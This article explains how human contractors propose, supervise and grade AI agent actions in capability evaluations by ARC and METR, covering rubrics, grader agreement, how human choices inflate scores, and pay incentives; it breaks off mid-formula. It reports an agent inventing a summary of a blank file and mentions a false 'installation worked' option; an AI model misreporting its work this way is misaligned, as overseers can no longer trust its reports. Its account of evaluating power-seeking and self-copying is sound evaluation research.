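# Human contractors in AI capability evaluations: how they propose and grade model actions, and how far their judgements can be trusted

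## What are these contractors hired to do, and why does an evaluation need them?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. Software can score many of these tests on its own, for example by running code the model has written and checking whether it works. Other evaluations depend on paid people, most of them contractors who work by the hour or the task and are not staff. They suggest what a model should do next, explain in writing why a step is good or bad, monitor the model while it works, or grade what it produces.

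One early project that combined all of this was the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California. In July 2022 it sought three to ten contractors to join the three or four contractors and interns it already had. Beth Barnes, who ran the project, wanted to know how close language models were to being able to seek power, which in practice meant gaining money and making copies of themselves. In *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)*, Barnes (2022) told applicants that they would "essentially simulate the environment of a text-based game" while a model pursued those goals. They would also propose good actions, evaluate the actions the model suggested, and explain why an option was good or bad. The team would also identify steps that a power-seeking operation needed and that looked very hard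 for current models. It would then try to show that a model could avoid the step, or could complete it with a better prompt, further training or a helper program.

In a job listing for someone to manage these contractors, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) said the project aimed to understand what danger from AI would look like, find out how far off it was, and create measurements on which AI companies could base commitments. For example, a company might commit that if a model passed a capability threshold, the company would not train a larger one until that model also passed an alignment threshold (roughly, for reliably doing what its developers intend). ARC therefore wanted people outside the team to take its measurements seriously. The project's team is now a separate organisation called METR, which has produced much of the public record of this kind of work.

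### Agents, actions and trajectories

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, evaluators connect it to a small program that sends it a task and a list of available commands, runs the command the model writes back, and returns the result so the model can write the next command. The model and the program together make an agent. ARC's team built four simple agents for *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). Each step is an action, such as a command, a message or a web request. The trajectory is the full record of the agent's actions on a task and their results.

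Barnes (2023), in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, presented part of a trajectory from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, one of the most capable models then open to the public. The model's task was to improve the program it was running in by adding to its own prompt a note of how much more text it had room for. It could run code, reason out loud, or delegate a subtask to a fresh copy of itself. The first copy delegated a sensible subtask, which was to find where the code already dealt with this. The second copy searched the code and saved the output to a file, which was blank because the search had found nothing. It then read the blank file, wrote that it had found some matches, and sent the first copy an entirely made-up summary of them.

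Grading only the outcome of this run would record a failure and little else. A grader who goes through it action by action can give credit for the delegation and the search, and mark exactly where things went wrong. This mattered a great deal in 2022 and 2023, when even the best public models seemed incapable of fairly basic steps towards copying themselves, according to ARC Evals (the project's name at the time). If graders had scored only outcomes, the models would have received zeros, with no indication of how far they were from succeeding.

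### Four kinds of work

ARC's contractors might do several jobs in one sitting, but the jobs require different skills and go wrong in different ways, so it helps to consider them separately.

The first job is proposing actions. The contractor looks at how far the agent has got and writes down what a competent person would do next. This takes knowledge of the task, and Barnes especially wanted people who knew about hacking or social engineering (tricking people into giving something away).

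Judging actions takes a different skill from proposing them. The contractor rates the model's options and writes out the reasons, so a researcher can tell whether a low-rated action was pointless, destructive, or a good idea at the wrong moment. METR later wanted the same skill in its own employees. Its *Research Assistant* listing, which closed to applications in January 2024, described a job that involved reading transcripts of agents at work, noting concrete mistakes, and thinking carefully about what makes an action good or bad. Such feedback can also be used to improve agents. *METR is hiring*, a recruitment post, called high-quality feedback on agent behaviour "a key bottleneck to improving agent performance", and METR planned to get it from skilled contractors. Better agents are useful to an evaluator because a badly set-up one makes the underlying model look weaker than it is.

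A person supervising an agent as it runs lets harmless actions through, blocks the others, and makes up a plausible result for each blocked action. They may also fix a mistake to see what happens next. Barnes wanted to know whether an agent would continue successfully once someone had fixed the three places where it failed, or would run into five new kinds of failure.

Finally, somebody has to grade the finished work, which may be a document, a piece of software or a whole trajectory. In ARC's 2023 report, the human overseers classed each run as complete, partly complete or not complete.

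As a fifth job, contractors often carry out the tasks themselves, so that evaluators can find out how long a skilled person needs. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) measures the difficulty of its older tasks this way, and most took human contractors eight hours or less. The people who do this job are called baseliners. Their work is easy to confuse with grading, but they don't judge what the model did.

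### When software cannot do the scoring

The obvious alternative to hiring contractors is to grade models with code. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model writes a change to the code, and a program checks it against tests that came with the original human fix. The tests run quickly, anyone can reuse them, and every model is graded the same way. An evaluation needs people when automatic grading fails, which it does in a few distinct ways.

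Evaluations sometimes need human graders because no one can write a test for everything that matters. Documentation, for example, is ordinary prose, and no program can easily check whether it is any good. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives an idea of how much such things matter. METR had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and the agent passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. Reviewers then read 15 of its submissions by hand and found none fit to go into the project as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed all their tests, so test scores alone could not have revealed the problem. Those four needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average, for tasks that took the original programmers 1.3 hours. The sample is small, covering one model and two projects that hold contributors to high standards, and METR calls the repair times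 very rough.

In other cases a test exists, but the standard that matters is a professional's judgement. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code), four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore scored models relative to that 68%, so a raw acceptance rate of 34% would become a score of 50%. After that correction, roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would still have been rejected. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem.

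METR notes that the comparison is not quite fair, because the agents got one attempt, whereas a human programmer would revise after comments. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but the gap between the two standards is likely to remain.

Tests can also be too strict. *Separating signal from noise*, OpenAI's review of flaws in coding benchmarks, explains that this happens because tests are written to check one particular change, so a model that solves the same problem differently may fail. METR looked for this fault among the problems in its own study and found it in only one of 27. That is reassuring about SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened for the fault, but less so about unscreened benchmarks.

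The remaining difficulty is that some environments cannot safely be real. Barnes's team put the model on a server and let its commands run where possible, but it could not let an agent commit crimes, spam strangers or use large amounts of resources, and it could not wait a week whenever the agent decided to. When an agent sent an email, ARC Evals intercepted it and passed it to a researcher, whose reply depended on what the email said and on the experiment's instructions. This protects the public but makes the measurement somewhat less reliable, because if the agent is trying to trick somebody out of a password, the person playing the victim strongly influences whether the trick works.

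### Rubrics, gold sets, and graders who agree and are wrong

Barnes told the same audience in 2023 that the need for humans made these evaluations "both subjective and pretty expensive". The expense did not worry her much, because a company about to spend hundreds of millions on a training run could reasonably spend a few per cent of that on checking whether the result was dangerous. She saw subjectivity as the harder problem, particularly if governments or companies were going to base rules on the results, because nobody wants the outcome to depend on whether the auditor likes the company. She proposed writing detailed instructions for the human, making them as procedural as possible, and accepting that some "wiggle room" would remain.

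The usual tool for this is a rubric, the written criteria and scale that graders use. In the 2025 study, METR's reviewers used a simple one, marking yes or no for faults in each of five areas: core function, tests, documentation, formatting and other aspects of code quality. A submission counted as complete only if it had none. Graders using a rubric like this still have to judge whether code is "brittle", for example, but they have a narrower question to answer.

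A gold set is a collection of items that trusted experts have already rated. New graders can practise on it, and a manager can slip its items into the ordinary work to see whose ratings differ from the experts'. A contractor manager hired by ARC might have had to start with about 100 expert ratings of complex trajectories and get contractors to extend them into a large dataset of nearly the same quality.

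Both tools help graders to be consistent, which is easy to mistake for being correct. Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different graders rate the same items, while validity is whether a rating measures what it is meant to measure. Suppose two graders read only the summary that the agent invented for a blank file. The summary is clear and confident and answers the question, so both graders wrongly mark the subtask complete. A third grader opens the file, finds it empty and marks the subtask failed. The third grader is right, but would be the outlier on any measure of agreement.

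A sound automatic test gives the same verdict every time it runs on the same code, which makes it about as reliable as a measurement can be, yet METR's maintainers would have refused half of the changes that passed. The maintainers' judgements were closer to the standard that counts in practice, but less consistent. They refused about a third of the human changes that their own projects had once accepted, though on average they rated those changes as 90% of the way to acceptable. They seem to have recognised good work but differed over the finishing touches. They were working without their usual automated checks, which may account for some of the refusals.

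### From single steps to research judgement

The project kept the 2022 job after it was renamed METR, listing it as a remote role called "Model Interaction Contractor". But as agents improved, paying people to judge whether a command was sensible became less useful. A later contract role, in METR's *Task Development Engineer* listing, consists of inventing difficult new tasks, checking that they are solvable and correctly specified, and baselining and scoring tasks within the contractor's own field. The work now requires a specialist, whereas in 2022 Barnes would take people without much computer knowledge if they could pair up with someone who had it.

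Contractors also have larger pieces of work to grade. By early 2026 the best models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had nearly exhausted METR's expanded set of tasks, and the organisation needed much longer ones. In OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, professionals compare finished pieces of work from their own occupations. The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also includes the warning that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

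Two of the tasks in that update show why. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

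People who design evaluations for a living are probably the best-qualified graders for the first task. But they also have firm ideas about what a good evaluation looks like, and no test suite or answer key exists to show whether a design they rejected would have worked. A grader who was unsure about a single command, by contrast, could often run it and see the result.

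## How does a step-by-step session work, and what does human help do to the score?

ARC's contractors worked in an interface that the team had built. ARC Evals' *Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus*, a job listing for someone to improve the interface, describes the procedure. The model works through a task one step at a time, writing several options for its next action at each step. A contractor adds more options and rates the model's. Then either the model or a person chooses which action the program carries out.

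Suppose an agent is installing a program on a rented server, and the installation fails because the agent isn't allowed to write to a folder. The model generates four options: repeat the command, repeat it with administrator rights, delete the folder and start again, or report that the installation worked. The contractor rates the second option highly and the false report lowest, explains why, and adds a fifth option, checking who owns the folder. If a person chooses the next action, the run may continue with one the model didn't write.

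When the model delegates subtasks to copies of itself, contractors and researchers can view the whole task as a tree and see which branches went well. In the run with the blank file, a tree would show that the fault lay in the copy that ran the search. Contractors also tag steps with the ability or difficulty they show, which in the server example might be "reading error messages". A researcher could later find every step with that tag across many tasks.

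METR later built these functions into Vivaria, its platform for running agents. According to METR's *Comparison with Inspect* (2024), people could rate, tag and comment on each option and the rest of the trajectory. They could ask the agent for more options, or hold an action until someone approved it. They could also return to an earlier point, change the agent's settings and rerun it from there, which lets an evaluator try two different actions from the same position and compare what follows.

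Evaluators could switch on human input with a setting that METR's *How to run an agent on a task* calls "intervention mode". According to the code in METR's *pyhooks Python package*, the agent sent the server its full list of options, the transcript so far and the name of the model that would rate the options. If no choice came back, the agent waited until a person made one. The server received the rejected options along with the chosen one, so a researcher could check afterwards how much the choice had mattered.

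METR is winding down new development of Vivaria and recommends Inspect, the evaluation framework of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), for new projects. Inspect has a simpler prototype of the same idea. According to UK AISI, a person approves the agent's commands. When the agent stops issuing them, the person decides whether it should continue, take a new question or finish.

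### What the record is for

The most direct use of the record is to find the steps where a model fails. Because it holds several rated options for each step, readers can tell whether the model wrote a good option but chose a bad one, or wrote no good options at all, which an ordinary transcript doesn't show. A better way of choosing might fix the first kind of failure but would not fix the second. ARC Evals also wanted to use the data to improve the program around the model, for example by having it ask the model whether it was stuck and restart if so.

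Another use is to tell spurious failures from real ones. ARC Evals' guidelines on drawing out a model's full abilities call a failure "spurious" if it is unrelated to underlying ability and a little training or a bug fix would remove it on almost any task, such as when a program accidentally cuts off the task instructions. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept, has no obvious fix. Some failures are tradeoffs, where a fix that helps on one task would hurt on another. An agent that checks every step for mistakes may use up its text allowance before it finishes, but an agent that never checks will fail on other tasks.

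The guidelines ask evaluators to correct every spurious failure in the final test. They can fix the fault and rerun the task, patch it and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. Real failures still count, but evaluators should already have tried to remove them on a separate set of practice tasks. This is deliberately generous to the model, to avoid underestimating a dangerous ability. But the score then depends heavily on whoever reads the transcript and decides whether a failure was spurious or real. ARC Evals offered some tests for making that decision. An attentive person without special knowledge should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure, and the same mistake should recur in the same direction. Contractors' tags would help with the second test. ARC Evals had not checked whether its categories worked in practice, and called its recommendations "somewhat informed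 and reasoned guesses only".

The record can also serve as training data. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs. They trained a model to predict the labels on 800 of the runs, which raised its accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%. Such a model could help an agent choose between possible actions. But a contractor's suggested actions can amount to a worked solution, so a developer who trains a model on them can no longer use the same tasks to test it.

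### What choosing does to the score

Human selection can greatly change a result, even when each choice seems to help the model only a little. A model with a 0.7 chance of a good action at each step of a ten-step task has a 2.8% chance (0.7¹⁰) of getting all ten right on its own.

If the model instead writes four options at each step, the chance that all four are bad is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, so at least one is good 99.2% of the time. With a person who always picks a good option when there is one, the model has a 0.992¹⁰, or 92%, chance of finishing all ten steps. If the person does so only 90% of the time, the chance of success per step is 0.9 × 0.992, or 89.3%, and the chance of finishing falls to 32%.

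| Who chooses | Good action at each step | All ten steps good |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the model writes one action | 70% | 2.8% |
| A person picking at random from four | 70% | 2.8% |
| A person who picks a good option 90% of the time when one exists | 89.3% | 32% |
| A perfect chooser | 99.2% | 92% |

The random chooser shows that extra options don't raise the score by themselves, so all of the improvement comes from the chooser's judgement. The 90% chooser is less skilled than it sounds, because picking at random would find a good option about 71% of the time when one exists. Even so, this chooser's help makes the model look more than eleven times as successful.

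The calculation assumes that the four options are independent, which they seldom are. If a model misunderstands the error message, all four of its options may share the mistake. In the extreme case where the options at each step are either all good or all bad, a perfect chooser makes no difference and the model's success rate is still 2.8%. The calculation also leaves out actions written by the contractor. If the contractor adds a good action at every step and a perfect chooser is allowed to pick it, every run will succeed regardless of the model's ability, so the score will reflect the contractor's ability instead.

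It also assumes that every step is equally difficult and that a single bad action ruins the run. Real agents often recover from bad actions. In the successful runs that Fan and colleagues examined, 4% to 14% of steps were wrong, depending on the source of the tasks. A real model with a 0.7 chance of a good action would therefore probably finish alone more than 2.8% of the time, and human help would multiply its success rate by less.

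A helped score is still useful because it indicates what the agent might achieve with a good automatic selector. Fan and colleagues tried something similar with whole runs, asking models to select the best of eight attempts at tasks from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. A perfect selector would have scored 77.4%. The best automatic one reached 64.2%, while taking the most common answer gave 49.1%. So this agent's score with a perfect human selector would overstate what it could do with the automatic selectors then available, while its score without help would understate it.

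A report on a session like ARC's therefore has to state how many options the model wrote at each step, who chose between them, whether actions written by people could be chosen, and how often they were. It should also give the same model's score on the same tasks with no human choosing. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a score of 32% is due mostly to the model or to its helper.

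### Can an evaluator subtract the help?

Evaluators can let an expert help the model and then try to correct the score for that help. This would be particularly useful when a model succeeds so rarely alone that they would need hundreds of attempts to see it happen. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested one such method, called expert best-of-N. At each step, the model writes 16 options, and the program sorts them by how likely the model was to write them, starting with the most likely. An expert then goes down the list and takes the first option that seems likely to make progress.

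The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the model has received. Choosing option *i* multiplies the estimated chance of unaided success by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), which is a half for the first option, a sixth for the second and a twelfth for the third. Multiplying these factors over all the steps gives the estimate for the task.

The estimates were far too low on all ten tasks and bore little relation to the true rates. In one exercise, the model only had to submit the number 1 and keep doubling it. GPT-3.5 did this without help 96% of the time, but the method's estimate was 0.4%. GPT-4o solved a problem about quantities of freon 91% of the time, against an estimate of 0.2%. The study used only three helped runs per task and left out any that failed. Leaving out failed runs can only have raised the estimates, so it does not explain why they were so low.

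The fault is in the correction factor, which can never be more than a half. It should be close to one when nearly all of the model's options at a step are good, because the expert then contributes almost nothing. If the expert accepts the model's top-ranked option at each of ten easy steps, the estimate is about one in a thousand.

Højmark and colleagues also argue that no general formula could convert this count of help into a success rate. If someone keeps adding trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", to the end of an easy task, the true success rate hardly changes, but the recorded help grows with every step until it equals that of a hard task. The two tasks then have the same amount of help but very different success rates. A different factor might reduce the problem, but the researchers did not expect it to go away.

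The same study also tested a method that, like the ten-step calculation above, multiplies success rates along a fixed sequence. The method split each task into milestones and measured how often the agent got from each to the next. It worked well when the researchers counted a run as successful only if it passed every milestone in order. But agents can also reach the right answer by routes the evaluator didn't plan. When the researchers looked only at the final answer, the method's estimates were consistently too low, and the true rate fell outside its margin of error on seven of the ten tasks. In a puzzle that led the agent through a series of folders, the estimated success rate was 39% and the actual rate was 79%.

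### Approval and intervention during a run

In ARC's 2023 tests, the agents were meant to work without help. A human overseer watched each run and often reviewed actions that would affect the outside world before the program carried them out. ARC Evals said overseers approved every action in the web browser, but experimenters sometimes let several routine or low-risk steps run without separate approval.

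*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* accounts for the interventions in all 48 runs. Overseers simulated results such as replies to emails. When a model declined a task, they edited its text so that it would continue, because ARC was testing ability, not willingness. Their rule was to edit as little as possible and never to add anything that would help with the task itself. They also made up for faults in ARC's software. In one run, the browsing tool showed the agent a box outside the visible window, so the overseer scrolled the page to let the agent type in it. In the only other intervention, an overseer ended a browsing session that had run into a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors. The agent tried other approaches and still failed.

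These interventions were modest, and the published transcripts mark human edits with a coloured border. Even modest help needs to be recorded, because it can raise the score substantially. In the ten-step example, letting a person repair one bad action per run raises the chance of finishing from 2.8% to 15%.

Approval can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Suppose the overseer blocks every bad action and the agent gets one more try at that step, again with a 70% chance of choosing a good action. The chance of a good action at each step rises to 91%, and the chance of finishing the task rises to 39%. An overseer who blocks actions only when they are dangerous interferes less, but the agent still learns that one route is closed. The log should therefore record the agent's proposed action, the overseer's response, the reason for it, and whether the agent then tried again.

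METR later automated some of this supervision. The Vivaria code ran an automatic safety check on an agent's shell commands before executing them. Models also needed explicit permission to work unsupervised on tasks with full internet access. An automatic check at least applies the same rule in every run, so it is easier to describe in a report than an overseer's discretion.

### What happens when people label the steps

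Fan and colleagues trace human labelling of individual steps back to PRM800K, a 2023 dataset with about 800,000 labelled steps from model solutions to mathematics problems. Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct and reasonable but brought the solution no closer. Labellers could see the correct final answer but had no worked solution that might have biased them towards one method.

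At first those labellers worked much as ARC's contractors did. They rated several alternatives at each step and could write their own if all of the model's were bad. This was slow. Many solutions got stuck in long strings of sensible steps that made no progress, and others needed constant help. The project switched to complete solutions written in advance, and labellers stopped rating at the first error. The early phase supplied only about 5% of the labels.

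Stopping at the first error suits a proof better than an agent, which may notice and correct its mistake. Fan and colleagues therefore had their labellers label whole runs. A step scored +1 if it was correct and clearly advanced the task, 0 if it was reasonable but had little or no clear effect, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. For example, requesting a valid web page that turned out to be unavailable scored 0. After a −1, every later step that depended on the mistake also scored −1, until the agent corrected it or moved on to something unrelated.

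Two people with computing degrees labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.767. That is good agreement, and many projects disclose less. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating agents gave no chance-corrected figure.

There are two reasons for caution. Under the rule about dependent errors, one judgement about where a run went wrong can settle a dozen labels, so the 8,509 steps represent far fewer separate decisions. The labellers could also see labels from three AI models as they worked. To check the effect of this, Fan and colleagues had different people relabel 100 of the runs without the models' labels. The new labels matched the originals 84.06% of the time, and the researchers concluded that the models had mostly made the job easier without biasing it much. That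 seems plausible, particularly as the models' own labels matched the final ones only 67–72% of the time. But because the check compares new labels with the final agreed ones, it doesn't show how often two people working without the models' labels would agree with each other.

Counting the steps labelled good is also a poor way to measure capability. The smallest model in the study completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high proportion of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks and so had less time to make mistakes.

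Finding the step that caused a failure is much harder than labelling steps one by one. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 22 graduate students failed runs averaging 156 steps. The students knew that each run had failed and could read all of it. They had to find the earliest decisive mistake that the agent never repaired. In one run, an agent planning a trip recorded the price of a room for one night as the price for two. Later checks caught a different error in the budget but not this one.

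Pairs of students chose exactly the same step 40.3% of the time. If they had picked steps at random from a run of that length, they would have agreed less than 1% of the time. Their answers were within five steps of each other 50.3% of the time, and more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. This disagreement is a problem for sorting failures into spurious and real, because the verdict may depend on which step the grader blames. Zhang and colleagues had two experts settle the disagreements, and dropped 60 of the 1,200 reviewed runs because the case was ambiguous or the label poorly supported.

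### Judging a step before its outcome is known

Unlike the students, a contractor rating options in a live session doesn't have the benefit of hindsight, and neither does an overseer deciding whether to let an email go out. Whether they can judge a step well depends on what is wrong with it. If an agent makes up the contents of a blank file, misreads an error message or breaks a rule it was given, a grader who checks the evidence can mark the action down immediately.

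Exploratory steps are harder to judge. Opening a log file may reveal the cause of a fault or waste a step, and until the file is open, the grader can only estimate which is more likely. Fan and colleagues found that neutral steps were the hardest for automated graders to judge. They explained that the value of such a step often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent uses what it found.

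Their instructions to the automated graders contain the same difficulty. A grader must judge each step only on the information available at the time. It may also give a 0 instead of a −1 for a false statement that nothing later relies on, but it can't know that without reading ahead. Both rules are reasonable, but the first is about whether the agent made a sensible decision, and the second is about whether the decision did any damage.

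A contractor can rate an action twice, once before it runs and again once its effects are known. The first rating has to be locked, or the contractor will be tempted to change it to fit the result. A high first rating followed by a low second one suggests bad luck or a fault in the environment. If both ratings are low, the model probably made a poor decision, and it would be harder to justify fixing the failure and letting the run continue.

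## How are contractors chosen, trained and paid?

In 2022 ARC advertised for people to make these judgements on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI alignment. Barnes offered $50 an hour and wanted people who could work at least 20 hours a week. They could work remotely, though being in a time zone close to Pacific time was a slight advantage. She thought there would probably be at least two months of work. She posted the advert on 19 July and was still looking for people on 9 September.

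The contract work doubled as a trial for permanent jobs. Barnes expected to hire one to three people over the following few months, and thought doing well at the task would be a good sign that someone suited the role. The trial could also rule out people who were interested in the subject but lacked the patience to rate one action after another. Nathan Helm-Burger, who had a grant to move into AI safety, offered to work full-time for nothing. Helm-Burger worked only briefly, for pay, and later reported having been too busy thinking about how to improve the process, and what it meant for the wider world, to be much use at the work itself.

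The Alignment Research Center later advertised for a manager to recruit, train and supervise skilled contractors, and to help them feel motivated and part of a team. One task it had in mind for the contractors was to find the strongest open-source language model and install it on a fresh server, using only typed commands. The manager also had to be able to produce good data on such tasks, and was responsible for clear instructions and appropriate incentives. That seems right, because contractors who misread a vague instruction or hurry to earn a bonus are responding to how someone else set up the job. In December 2023, METR was recruiting a "Human Data Lead" to do much the same work.

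ARC's rate was close to what METR later paid employees for similar work. A research assistant at METR earned $108,000 a year, or about $52 an hour for a 40-hour week. But contractors usually have no paid holiday and much less job security than employees.

### Hiring directly or through a vendor

ARC's manager might also have had to run a small comparison of outside contracting services and decide which, if any, could produce good enough data. Firms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI supply people to AI companies, mostly to produce training data. The work often closely resembles evaluation. For example, the job in Mercor's listing *ML Engineer (Coding Agent Experience)* is to grade code that models have written, write the reference answers used in grading, and flag approaches that would seem to work in training but fail in real use.

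A vendor's main advantages are speed and range. Mercor keeps one listing open for each field and draws on the applicants when a project begins, often at short notice. An evaluator who suddenly needs a radiologist or a lawyer would struggle to find one through a forum post. But specialists can be expensive. Comparable machine learning projects at Mercor have paid $70 to $120 an hour, and EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* describes a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

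A service with a lower hourly rate can also cost more per usable rating. Suppose graders at one service cost $60 an hour and those at another cost $100, and both rate four trajectories an hour. If half of the first service's ratings are usable and 90% of the second's are, each usable rating costs $30 from the first and about $28 from the second. The second service also leaves the evaluator far fewer bad ratings to find and throw away. A fair comparison would therefore give both services the same instructions and items, including some that experts had already rated.

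Hiring directly lets the evaluator know who the graders are, how they trained and what they earn. A vendor may not share all of that information. Using a vendor may also create a conflict of interest. The vendor Mercor's clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to the Wall Street Journal report *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026). An independent evaluator who used Mercor might hire someone who had recently helped train the model under test. That person would usefully know the model's weaknesses, but might also recognise its style when the evaluator was trying to hide which model had done the work.

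### What training consists of

Training normally starts with written instructions. ARC wanted its manager to ask researchers how contractors should generate the labels, then turn the answers into clear instructions. For trajectories like the one with the blank file, these might say that an agent's summary is not evidence of what it found, and that graders must open the file. A worked example would show a whole trajectory with an expert's rating and reasons for each action. It should include some borderline actions, since few graders need help with obvious ones.

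The next stage is a qualifying test. METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, an advert for baseliners, offers applicants a paid assessment task that METR expected to take between 15 minutes and eight hours. Applicants who do well don't need formal credentials. Paying for the test probably attracts busy professionals who wouldn't work a day for free. OpenAI, by contrast, vetted the professional backgrounds of its experts for GDPval. A qualifying test is suitable only if it resembles the job, because someone who is excellent at setting up a server may be poor at explaining why another person's attempt went wrong.

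New graders then practise on a gold set. They should commit to a rating before they see the expert's, so that the manager can tell how they would rate alone. ARC's listing also mentions mentoring and pairing, which Barnes had already suggested for people with little computer knowledge. A newcomer paired with an experienced grader learns how that person approaches a trajectory, such as which files to open first, but can also pick up their quirks. Promoting a good grader to review other people's work carries the same risk, because the reviewer's habits affect every rating they correct.

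Outsiders cannot easily tell how much any of this improves ratings. The ARC and METR listings describe what the training should achieve but give no measurements of its effect. To measure it, a manager could randomly assign new contractors to start with or without the training, then compare their ratings of new items with those of experts who did not help write the instructions. If the same experts wrote the instructions and supplied the correct answers, contractors could score well by learning those experts' mistakes.

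The evidence about expertise is better, though it concerns doing tasks and not grading them. Kwa, West and colleagues (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025) timed contractors and METR's own staff on issues from METR's internal code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. There were only five issues, but the difference is large. If an outside grader needs even a few times as long as a maintainer to understand a change, and has only an hour to review it, they will probably miss things the maintainer would catch.

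### What each kind of pay rewards

Pay affects how long graders look at the evidence. At a piece rate of $20 per trajectory, for example, a grader would make $60 an hour by spending 20 minutes on each one and $120 an hour by spending ten. In the blank-file case, a grader who takes the time to open the file gets the right answer but earns less per hour.

Hourly pay, which ARC used, removes that penalty. It suits work where contractors have to write out their reasons or think about what a model would need to do next. But contractors earn as much for slow work as for careful work, so the manager has to know roughly how long an item should take. A strict time limit brings back some of the pressure of piece rates.

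The effect of a quality bonus depends on how the manager defines quality. If the bonus goes to graders who match the majority, they have a reason to guess what others will say. If only one grader opens a file and finds it blank, that grader loses the bonus despite being right. Rewarding agreement with expert ratings is better if the experts have checked the evidence. A manager can also pay extra when a reviewer reads the work and finds it thorough, as METR has done. This costs more, but it can reward a well-argued minority view.

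### How pay affected METR's human baselines

These choices can influence a published result, as the baselines METR collects from contractors show. METR reports a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task the model can complete half the time. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes, so the contractors' speed directly affects the model's time horizon.

The advert for baseliners offered $100 an hour, plus a bonus for success and a larger one for the fastest success. Both bonuses were proportional to the average time baseliners took to finish the task. For a task averaging four hours, three contractors might have earned the following:

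| Result | Base pay | Bonuses | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest success, in 3 hours | $300 | $600 | $300 |
| Slower success, in 5 hours | $500 | $200 | $140 |
| Gives up after 4 hours | $400 | none | $100 |

The faster contractor earned more than twice as much per hour as the slower one. For tasks with a continuous score, the larger bonus went to the highest score rather than the fastest time, so contractors had less reason to rush. METR wanted people to work quickly, but let them stop the clock for breaks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the speed bonus pushes measured times towards the shortest a person could manage.

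The scheme could also have given contractors a financial reason to abandon long tasks. A contractor well into an eight-hour task might see a 20% chance of finishing in the next four hours. With a success bonus of $400, continuing would add an average of $80 to the base pay, or $20 an hour. A new four-hour task with an 80% chance of success would add an average of $160, or $40 an hour. If METR had another task available, the contractor would expect to earn more by switching, even though staying might have produced a success and a much longer recorded time. This calculation ignores the speed bonus, which someone so far behind would be unlikely to win.

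Many attempts failed, and Kwa and colleagues used 286 successful attempts out of about 460 at the tasks in HCAST, METR's main collection of software tasks. The baseliners were professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, so lack of skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that at least one contractor succeeded on 110 of the 189 tasks in the full collection. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that even after METR expanded its tests to 228 tasks, 29% of them had an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. It also reports that people usually made about four attempts per task, which leaves few successes to average.

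### What happens when failed attempts count

For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts and ignores the failures. Suppose two contractors finish a task in two hours and four hours, and a third gives up after eight. The geometric mean of the two successes is √(2 × 4), or about 2.8 hours. If the third contractor would have needed at least eight hours to finish, the mean for all three is at least ∛(2 × 4 × 8), or four hours. A model that succeeds on such tasks half the time therefore has a horizon of about 2.8 hours if the failure is ignored and at least four hours if it is included.

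In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how much this matters across METR's data. Accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%, which would turn a two-hour horizon into about two and a half to three hours. Kwa and colleagues had found that horizons doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, the correction equals two and a half to four months of progress.

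METR (2026) had already explained that it left out failures because baseliners often failed for reasons irrelevant to the task's difficulty. If the third contractor stopped because of a broken internet connection, the eight hours would not be evidence of how long the task takes. METR also acknowledged that different conventions for human times could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, and thought consistency mattered most. Both positions are reasonable, and deciding between them would require knowing why each attempt failed. METR has screen and audio recordings that could help. Until someone checks, the 28–47% is best treated as the size of the uncertainty, not as a correction to apply to every horizon.

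The reanalysis is more reassuring about the rate of progress. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried, and the formula METR uses shows why. Kwa and colleagues model a model's chance of success as

σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

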